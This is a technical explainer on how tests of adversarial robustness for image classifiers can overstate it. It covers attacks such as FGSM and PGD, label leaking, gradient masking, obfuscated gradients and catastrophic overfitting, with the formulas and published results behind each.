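# Information leakage and multiple attacks in tests of adversarial robustness

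## What does leakage mean when a defence is tested?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel's value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person cannot see the difference.

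The usual way to test a defence is to attack it and count how many test inputs the model still classifies correctly. This count can be far too high. One reason is leakage, which means that information flows along a path the tester had not considered, either during the test or while someone prepares its data. The literature uses the word for several different flows, which need separate definitions.

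### Threat model and robust accuracy

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they may do and what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness without one. The attacker may want any wrong label or, in a "targeted" attack, one particular label. In malware detection, for instance, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

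The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an input. A changed input $x'$ counts as an adversarial example for $x$ if it is within distance ε of $x$ and the model misclassifies it. The ℓ∞ norm measures distance as the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm measures it as the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. The budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

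A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but some can query it for class probabilities, others only for the top label, and some have the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend that testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided that it is easy to replace and that queries do not reveal it.

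With a budget fixed, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, gives it for a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\{\, f(X)=Y \ \text{and}\ f \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-robust at } X \,\},$$

where ε-robust means that the prediction stays the same for every input within distance ε of $X$. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. The difficulty is all in the word "every". In practice "robust accuracy" usually refers to something easier to compute: Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised the term, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for a model's accuracy on test inputs under one particular attack with fixed settings. The quantity in the formula is the true robust accuracy.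 The number in a results table is a measurement of it, and the measurement can only err in one direction, apart from chance in the choice of test inputs.

### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

An attack is a search for the change within the budget that raises the model's loss the most. Write the loss as $L(\theta, x, y)$, with θ the model's parameters and $y$ the true label; it is large when the model gives $y$ a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

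$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The step uses the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel move independently by up to ε. If the loss were linear in the input, the worst change would move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear model whose weight vector has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$, this shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed.

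FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 (pixels run from 0 to 1). For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst case, because the loss can curve between $x$ and the edge of the perturbation budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with the bending by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

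$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection Π moves the point back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The search usually starts at a random point near $x$, and a careful tester repeats it from several such points.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one objective:

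$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training against it. Adversarial training approximates both by perturbing a batch of training images with PGD against the current parameters, taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, and repeating this with the next batch. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network using seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

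Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network on clean and FGSM images, weighted equally. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested the network with the same attack they had used in training, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against other attacks.

The same doubt applies to adversarial training in general. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes it as optimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training reduces the highest loss that the attack found, and any higher loss that the attack missed does not contribute to training.

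### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check by running the model on it. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because the tester has tried only one search, with a particular loss function, set of starting points and number of steps. The inputs that one attack breaks are therefore a subset of the inputs that some attack could break, so the true robust accuracy on a test set is at most the accuracy under any one attack.

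The looseness of the bound shows in the results that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single CIFAR-10 network, always with the same budget:

| Attack | Access | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, computed on a copy trained only on clean images | black-box | 85.6% |
| FGSM, computed on an independently trained copy | black-box | 67.0% |
| FGSM | white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | white-box | 50.0% |
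| PGD, 20 steps | white-box | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Each accuracy under attack is a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy, but only the lowest is of much use. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the lowest figure was close to the limit of gradient-based attacks. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

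Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected loss under the worst allowed change and $\hat{L}(\theta, a)$ the expected loss under a given attack $a$. Then

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, a),$$

which is never negative. Ordinary test error has no such bias, and a larger test set makes it more precise. A larger test set does nothing about obscurity, because the attack misses the same sort of example each time. To see how large the gap was for published defences, Uesato and colleagues attacked several with SPSA, a method that estimates slopes by trying random changes and needs no gradient from the model. A CIFAR-10 defence called PixelDefend fell from 75% to below 10%. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, fell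 from 75% to zero. For adversarial training they could report only a figure somewhere below the 47% they began with.

Those defences interfered with the attacks in some way, but PGD can also miss adversarial examples on a network that nobody designed to obstruct it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) showed this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* by computing the exact answer. Their verifier expresses the question of whether an adversarial example exists near a given input as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, and a solver returns either an example or a proof that there is none. On one small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, PGD left an accuracy of 95.89%, close to the true figure of 95.62%. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, PGD left 60.78%, while the true figure was 51.02%. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial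 example lay close to the edge of the budget.

Exact answers are rarely available. The problem is NP-hard, as Melis and colleagues note, and complete verifiers can take time exponential in the size of the network. What remains feasible for some larger models is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness exists. It bounds the truth from below:

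$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The interval can be wide. For another of their MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues could only place the true robust accuracy between about 69% and 86% before the solver reached its time limit. PGD alone had given about 88%, which is above the interval.

Upper bounds on the accuracy of recent defences under attack still fall a long way. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested a CIFAR-10 defence that pairs each class with a dummy class. Attacked images tend to be classified as the dummy, which the defence then converts back into the correct label. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that many papers treat as the standard test, left the model with 58.61% accuracy. An attack that pushed the image away from both the class and its dummy reduced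 this to 29.52%. Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure, but that is the wrong word, because both figures are only upper bounds and their own experiment shows that the true accuracy is below 58.61%.

### Where the information goes

In tests of robustness, "leakage" covers information passing from the attack to the model, from the model to the attacker, and from a source model into a dataset. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies a different problem, the leakage of private training data, in which an attacker reconstructs training examples from a model.

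An attack can leak the true label to the model. FGSM uses the true label $y$ to compute the pattern it adds to an image, so the pattern can carry information about $y$, which a classifier is supposed to work out from the image alone. A model that has seen many such patterns in training can learn to infer the label from them. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) called this label leaking. Under its definition, an image's label has leaked if the model classifies the adversarial version correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when the attack did not use it.

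Leakage inflates the measured robust accuracy, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is within the attack budget. The inflated score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a worthless one. A real attacker may well know the true label too, but has no reason to choose a method that reveals it to the model.

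Testing a defence depends on information leaking from the model to the attacker, although in most of computer security a leak is a fault. An attack needs gradients, class probabilities or at least the final label to find adversarial examples. A defence can block one of these channels, deliberately or by accident, and leave the rest open. Gradient masking occurs when the gradients become useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist nearby. FGSM and PGD then fail, and the measured accuracy goes up. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacker can often still find a useful search direction by querying the model for labels or by switching to a different loss function. The attacker can also build adversarial examples on a similar model and use them against the defended one.

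Uesato and colleagues conclude that designers of defences should want their models to be transparent, meaning that some efficient attack can find most of the adversarial examples that exist. Without such an attack, nobody can tell whether a model passed a test because the defence was strong or because the test was weak. A company that runs a classifier may still prefer to give outsiders as little information as possible, which can make attacks harder but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

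Information can leak from a source model into a dataset when an experiment uses that model to make or alter training images and then trains a fresh model on them. Such experiments test what a model can learn from a certain kind of pattern in the data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a dataset that they took to contain only robust features, the patterns that still predict the label after any change within the budget. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) re-examined this case. Researchers have also built datasets meant to be predictive only through non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse within the budget.

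In data of that second kind, the images can carry faint robust features that the experimenter did not intend to include. This is called robust feature leakage. The fresh model's accuracy may still be correct, but the experimenter wrongly credits the non-robust features alone with a result that the robust ones helped to produce.

A dataset can also cause gradient masking. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the 2019 robust dataset, the networks' input gradients nearly vanished. They resisted gradient-based attacks but failed against others, even though nobody had added a masking component to the model.

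## How can an attack give the model the right answer?

Label leaking occurs when a model uses the perturbation to identify the true label. Kurakin and colleagues discovered it when they scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet and found that one of their networks was more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones.

### The ImageNet experiment

They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on batches of 32 photographs. In each batch, they attacked half the images using the network's current parameters and left the other half clean. They drew a separate ε at random for each attacked image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

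Kurakin and colleagues compared two one-step attacks. One was FGSM. The other never consults the true label: it takes the class that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$, and moves the image towards it,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

They then tested each network on 50,000 validation images, with the same attack that it had met in training:

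| Attack in training and test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, FGSM raised the network's accuracy by 12.1 points, so it must have corrected the network's mistakes on at least 6,000 of the 50,000 images. The perturbation must have produced the extra correct answers, because an attack that merely failed would have left accuracy near 76.6%.

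To count individual leaked labels, a tester has to attack each image twice, once with the true label and once without it, and count the images that the network gets right only when the attack uses the true label. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because FGSM caused many more errors than the leak corrected, so the error rate under attack stayed above the clean error rate. Labels can therefore leak even when accuracy under attack is below clean accuracy.

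Kurakin and colleagues believe that a one-step attack using the true label changes the image so simply and predictably that a network can learn to recognise the change. They did not isolate the pattern inside their network, but in a linear classifier we can derive it with a few lines of algebra.

### A linear example

Take a fixed classifier $g(x) = w\cdot x + b$ with labels $y = \pm 1$ and the logistic loss $L = \log(1 + e^{-y g(x)})$. The gradient with respect to the input is

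$$\nabla_x L = -\,\frac{y}{1+e^{\,y g(x)}}\;w.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the gradient is $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and FGSM gives

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

The attack adds the same pattern, $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, to every image with label +1 and the negative of that pattern to every image with label −1. The pattern does not depend on the image's content.

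Now train a second model on these perturbed images and their true labels. It can ignore the picture and simply measure the pattern:

$$s(x_{\text{adv}}) = -\mathrm{sign}(w)\cdot x_{\text{adv}} = -\mathrm{sign}(w)\cdot x + \varepsilon n y,$$

where $n$ is the number of non-zero weights. The term $-\mathrm{sign}(w)\cdot x$ comes from the clean image and acts as noise. If it stays within $\varepsilon n$ of some central value $c$ for every image, then checking whether $s$ lies above or below $c$ recovers every label.

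Suppose the images have 28 × 28 pixels, all the weights are non-zero and ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $\varepsilon n$ is 78.4. If the pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise term would have a standard deviation of 5.6, and the second model would almost never make a mistake, even if the clean images were noise unrelated to their labels. Pixels in real images vary together, which makes the noise term larger, and clipping the perturbed pixels to the valid range removes part of the pattern.

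This works because the source classifier stays fixed, the attack uses the true label, and the second model trains on the perturbed images. A model that has never met the pattern has no reason to connect it with the right label, and the same perturbation may well fool it. With more than two classes, the perturbation also depends on the image. For a linear classifier with one weight vector $w_j$ per class, which turns its scores into probabilities $p_j(x)$ with the usual softmax function, the gradient is

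$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j p_j(x)\,w_j - w_y.$$

The probabilities change from image to image, but only the true class has a weight vector with a negative coefficient, so the model can still decode the label, though less cleanly.

Replacing the true label with the fixed classifier's own prediction would not help much. The pattern would then encode that prediction, so if the fixed classifier is right 99% of the time, the second model can reach 99% accuracy by copying it.

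In adversarial training the attack normally goes through the gradients of the model that is being trained. A linear model cannot profit from its own FGSM perturbation. Its margin for the true label changes to

$$y\,g(x_{\text{adv}}) = y\,g(x) - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

which is always lower than before. A deep network can profit, but only if its loss is curved. The loss has to rise at the start of the step, because the step follows the gradient, and for the attack to help, the loss must then fall below its starting value before the step reaches its full length. The pattern also changes with every update of the parameters, so the network has to learn to produce the code and to recognise it at the same time.

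In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks do this. They trained ResNet18, a medium-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until it lost its robustness to PGD. They then assigned each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were the true one, and counted how often the network answered with the random label. Guessing would give 10%, and a working attack should give less, since FGSM moves the image away from the label it uses. For a network trained at ε = 16/255, the rate peaked above 90%. For one trained at 8/255, the more common budget, it peaked at about 40%, so the code in the perturbation determined only a minority of the answers.

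He and colleagues also varied the step length on a single test image. Short steps fooled the network, while steps close to the full ε made it output whichever label the attack had used, as expected from the curvature argument. A very small part of the network did most of the decoding. When they removed one of the 64 channels in the first layer of a network trained at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 points.

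### Networks that weaken the attack

Closing the leak did not make the ImageNet network robust. After training on the least-likely-class attack, the network scored 74.5% against that attack at ε = 8, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%. In a separate evaluation, Kurakin and colleagues applied the same attack in ten small steps, and accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Against an iterative version of FGSM, the trained network scored 23.5%, slightly below the undefended network's 26.4%.

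Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why. Training on one-step examples lowers the loss at $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, the point that the one-step attack finds. There are two ways to get this loss close to zero. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can bend so that the attack finds a poor point:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

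Only the left-hand side enters the training loss, so training does not specifically favor robustness. The parameters determine the attack as well as the classifier, so training can also reduce the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum, at which the model has learned to generate weak perturbations.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" examined the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack. On an undefended Inception v3, this attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find. On the trained network it reached 7%. The one-step and multi-step perturbations were also less aligned on the trained network, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. Its gradients were still large, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the undefended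 network, but they pointed in directions that did not help the attack.

A network might also pass the test only because it had become used to one kind of perturbation. If so, perturbations computed on it should still cause errors in other networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Inception v4, an undefended network with a different design. Perturbations computed on the undefended Inception v3 gave an error rate of 39.2%, while those computed on the trained network gave 31.1%. The trained network's perturbations were therefore weaker in general, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' account.

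In the simplest demonstration, Tramèr and colleagues moved each image by half the budget in a random direction before taking the gradient step. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps from the original image raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was more useful to the attacker than the network's own gradient close to the image.

Weak perturbations and label leaking both inflate measured robustness, but they can produce different scores. A harmless perturbation leaves accuracy about the same as on clean images. Accuracy can rise well above that level only if the perturbation contains information about the right answer. Both problems can occur in the same network.

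### What the remedies leave unfixed

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) compared several one-step training attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 pixel values. In the table, "most confusing class" means an attack that moves the image towards the wrong class to which the model gives the highest probability.

| Attack used in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
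| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

Target labels are less reliable than the ImageNet result suggested. The network trained on attacks towards the least likely class was 97.9% accurate under FGSM, higher than on clean images, but 0% accurate under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues did not see accuracy rise above the clean level in their main comparison, where they tested with the least-likely-class attack, but Wang and Zhang tested with FGSM, which again uses the true label. The choice of target also matters. Wang and Zhang argue that an attack towards the least likely class is weak because a small perturbation can rarely make an image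 look like something very different, so a network learns little from resisting it.

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's predicted label. This removes the surplus above clean accuracy. But when the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so the perturbation is the same as before. Any false robustness on those images therefore remains in the score, which now looks plausible.

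Adversarial training with predicted labels helped very little on ImageNet. The resulting network scored 40.9% under FGSM at ε = 8, against 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training. This is odd because the training attack differs from FGSM only on images that the network gets wrong, and Kurakin and colleagues do not explain it.

Random starts helped most in Wang and Zhang's comparison, raising the accuracy of FGSM training under seven-step PGD from 0.0% to 46.4%. But the gain depends on the settings. Label leaking and gradient masking returned when they trained with budgets of 12 or 16 pixel values, and on ImageNet at 16 they had to use two steps. Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on FGSM with a random start. It scored above 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. A small change in step size can also eliminate the gain. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni,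 Saberi and colleagues (2021) tested random-start training on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Training with a step of length ε reached 23.8% under PGD, but training with a step of 1.25ε reached 0.0%.

Taking several steps makes the perturbation more varied and harder to predict, which is presumably why label leaking vanished when Kurakin and colleagues used iterative attacks. The main drawback is the extra computation, since each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. A few steps may be enough. Wang and Zhang found that training with two steps of 8 pixel values gave 46.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 47.2% for seven steps of 2. But He and colleagues report that a network can still lose its robustness during multi-step training if the steps are too few or too large.

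Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to take some of the training perturbations from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken these attacks, because they don't use its gradients. The linear example also needs a fixed source to leak the label, but Tramèr and colleagues used the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the true label. For Inception v3, the worst error rate under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. Iterative attacks that used the network's own gradients remained about as damaging. In a note added in 2020, they report that a newer transfer attack had cut the accuracy of their best ImageNet model to 22%.

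### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training became attractive again in 2020, when Wong and colleagues showed that with a random start and a well-chosen step size it could nearly match training with PGD. They also described a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises.

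Catastrophic overfitting occurs during training, when a network that was robust to PGD loses that robustness, so a tester can recognise it only by tracking PGD accuracy over time. Label leaking and weak perturbations are possible explanations of how the network behaves after the collapse. Accuracy under FGSM need not exceed clean accuracy. For example, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapsed network with 80.8% accuracy on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under ten-step PGD.

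Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely than earlier work had. When Pan trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Saved copies of the network showed that most of the drop happened within about 75 batches. Over 100 batches that spanned the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine similarity between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The similarity began to decline 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell, which is too short a warning for anyone who checks once per epoch. The collapse did not show up at all under three-step PGD, where measured robust accuracy rose to 86%.

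The collapse was not visible in the training loss either. Pan kept a running average of the network's weights, and the averaged network stayed robust throughout. Pan also evaluated networks at points on the straight line between the averaged and collapsed weights. Along this line the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' argument that a robust network and one that has disabled the attack can have almost the same loss in one-step training.

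Researchers disagree about what the network learns as it collapses. He and colleagues hold that it learns to read the label in its own perturbations. A 2025 conference paper by Pan, Tang and colleagues, *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, builds on this idea and reports that after the collapse, label information from some images can transfer to others. Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer, and claim that the perturbations contain a faint trigger for each class. But in their own measurements, the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart in a stable network and overlapped completely in the collapsed one. If the collapsed network's perturbations still contain the label, it is much harder to detect than in the linear example, and the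 random-label test of He and colleagues remains the more direct evidence.

Other papers describe changes that accompany or precede the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share, though this could equally be a result of the collapse or a cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the attack begins to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. It proposes penalising changes in these abnormal examples during training, which effectively eliminates catastrophic overfitting, according to the paper.

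Pan also reproduces less encouraging results from a benchmark of fast training methods. N-AAER, a method in this family, scored 47.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it averaged 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. A spread larger than the average suggests that some runs collapsed. *SORA* (2026) sorts the many other fixes by their main strategy, such as adding random noise or adapting the step size. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, still say that fast adversarial training often suffers from the problem.

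Pan's own fix is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after every epoch and reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points from its best value. Without the reset, the method Pan applied it to collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as for a multi-step method that needs much more computation. The margin for error is small. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 triggered the reset an epoch too late, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. The reset also doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average loses its robustness too. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One collapsed run also kept a high PGD score on the validation images after losing its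 robustness on the test set, so a check based on that score would not have detected the collapse.

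## How can a model's gradients hide its weakness?

The networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied had learned during training to weaken one-step attacks. Other defences include a component designed to deny the attacker a usable gradient. A gradient can be useless because it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction, according to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). All these defences rely on the fact that a gradient describes how the loss responds to an infinitely small change in the image, while an attacker may change every pixel by several steps.

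### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and they trace it to three causes.

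A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, often because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 (about 8/255) can raise one from 0.68 to 0.711, which changes the seventh digit from 0 to 1. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack the encoding's designers had written for it. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they list for adversarial training alone.

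Stochastic gradients come from defences that use random numbers at test time. One such defence resizes each ImageNet photograph by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next. The designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of draws and left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out by sampling fresh draws $t$ at every step and averaging their gradients, a method called expectation over transformation:

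$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the stages. If each of 100 stages shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than 0.003% remains, and if each enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend has this structure because it uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy with an otherwise undefended network, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%. More recent defences apply the same idea with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many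 small steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, cites work by Kassis and colleagues showing that attacks on these defences had been using incorrect gradients.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. The claims held for the other two, which were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. The count of seven is slightly generous because it includes a method for detecting adversarial examples. Its inventors said they did not intend it as a defence, and Athalye and colleagues evaded it with high-confidence examples computed on the original classifier, without having to repair any gradient.

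### An overconfident model

A model needs no special component to lose its gradient. It can simply be too confident. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the true class, meaning its raw score before the softmax, and let $p_y$ be its probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

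$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

With two classes and a margin $m = z_y - z_o$ over the other class, $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x z_y \;+\; \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x z_o .$$

The two coefficients are equal in size, but a computer that works out $p_y$ first and then subtracts 1 does not treat them alike:

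| Margin $m$ | Exact true-class coefficient | In single precision | Wrong-class coefficient in single precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 17 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The zero comes from the sum $1 + e^{-m}$. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$. Anything smaller than half that gap, about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, disappears when the computer adds it to 1. Since $e^{-17}$ is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, the computed sum and $p_y$ are both exactly 1, and $p_y - 1$ is exactly 0. This happens for every margin above $24\ln 2$, or about 16.6. In half precision, which keeps 11 digits, the limit is about 7.6.

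The coefficient of the wrong class stays nonzero at much larger margins, because floating-point numbers are very closely spaced near zero and can represent a value as small as 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. At $m = 17$ the gradient therefore still includes the direction that raises the wrong class's logit, but no longer the direction that lowers the true class's logit. The whole gradient disappears when $e^{-m}$ becomes too small to represent. In single precision this happens at a margin of about 87, or 104 on hardware that keeps "denormal" numbers, which are very small values stored with fewer digits.

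Margins this large do occur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots, with no defence added. For one mark, ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a margin of 97.8, and the gradient was zero. (The wrong-class probability, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, is in the denormal range, so a machine that kept denormal numbers could have represented it.) A similar-looking mark with a margin of 36.6 gave a non-zero gradient. When the network had trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, all 1,000 bubble images tested gave a zero gradient at the first step of PGD.

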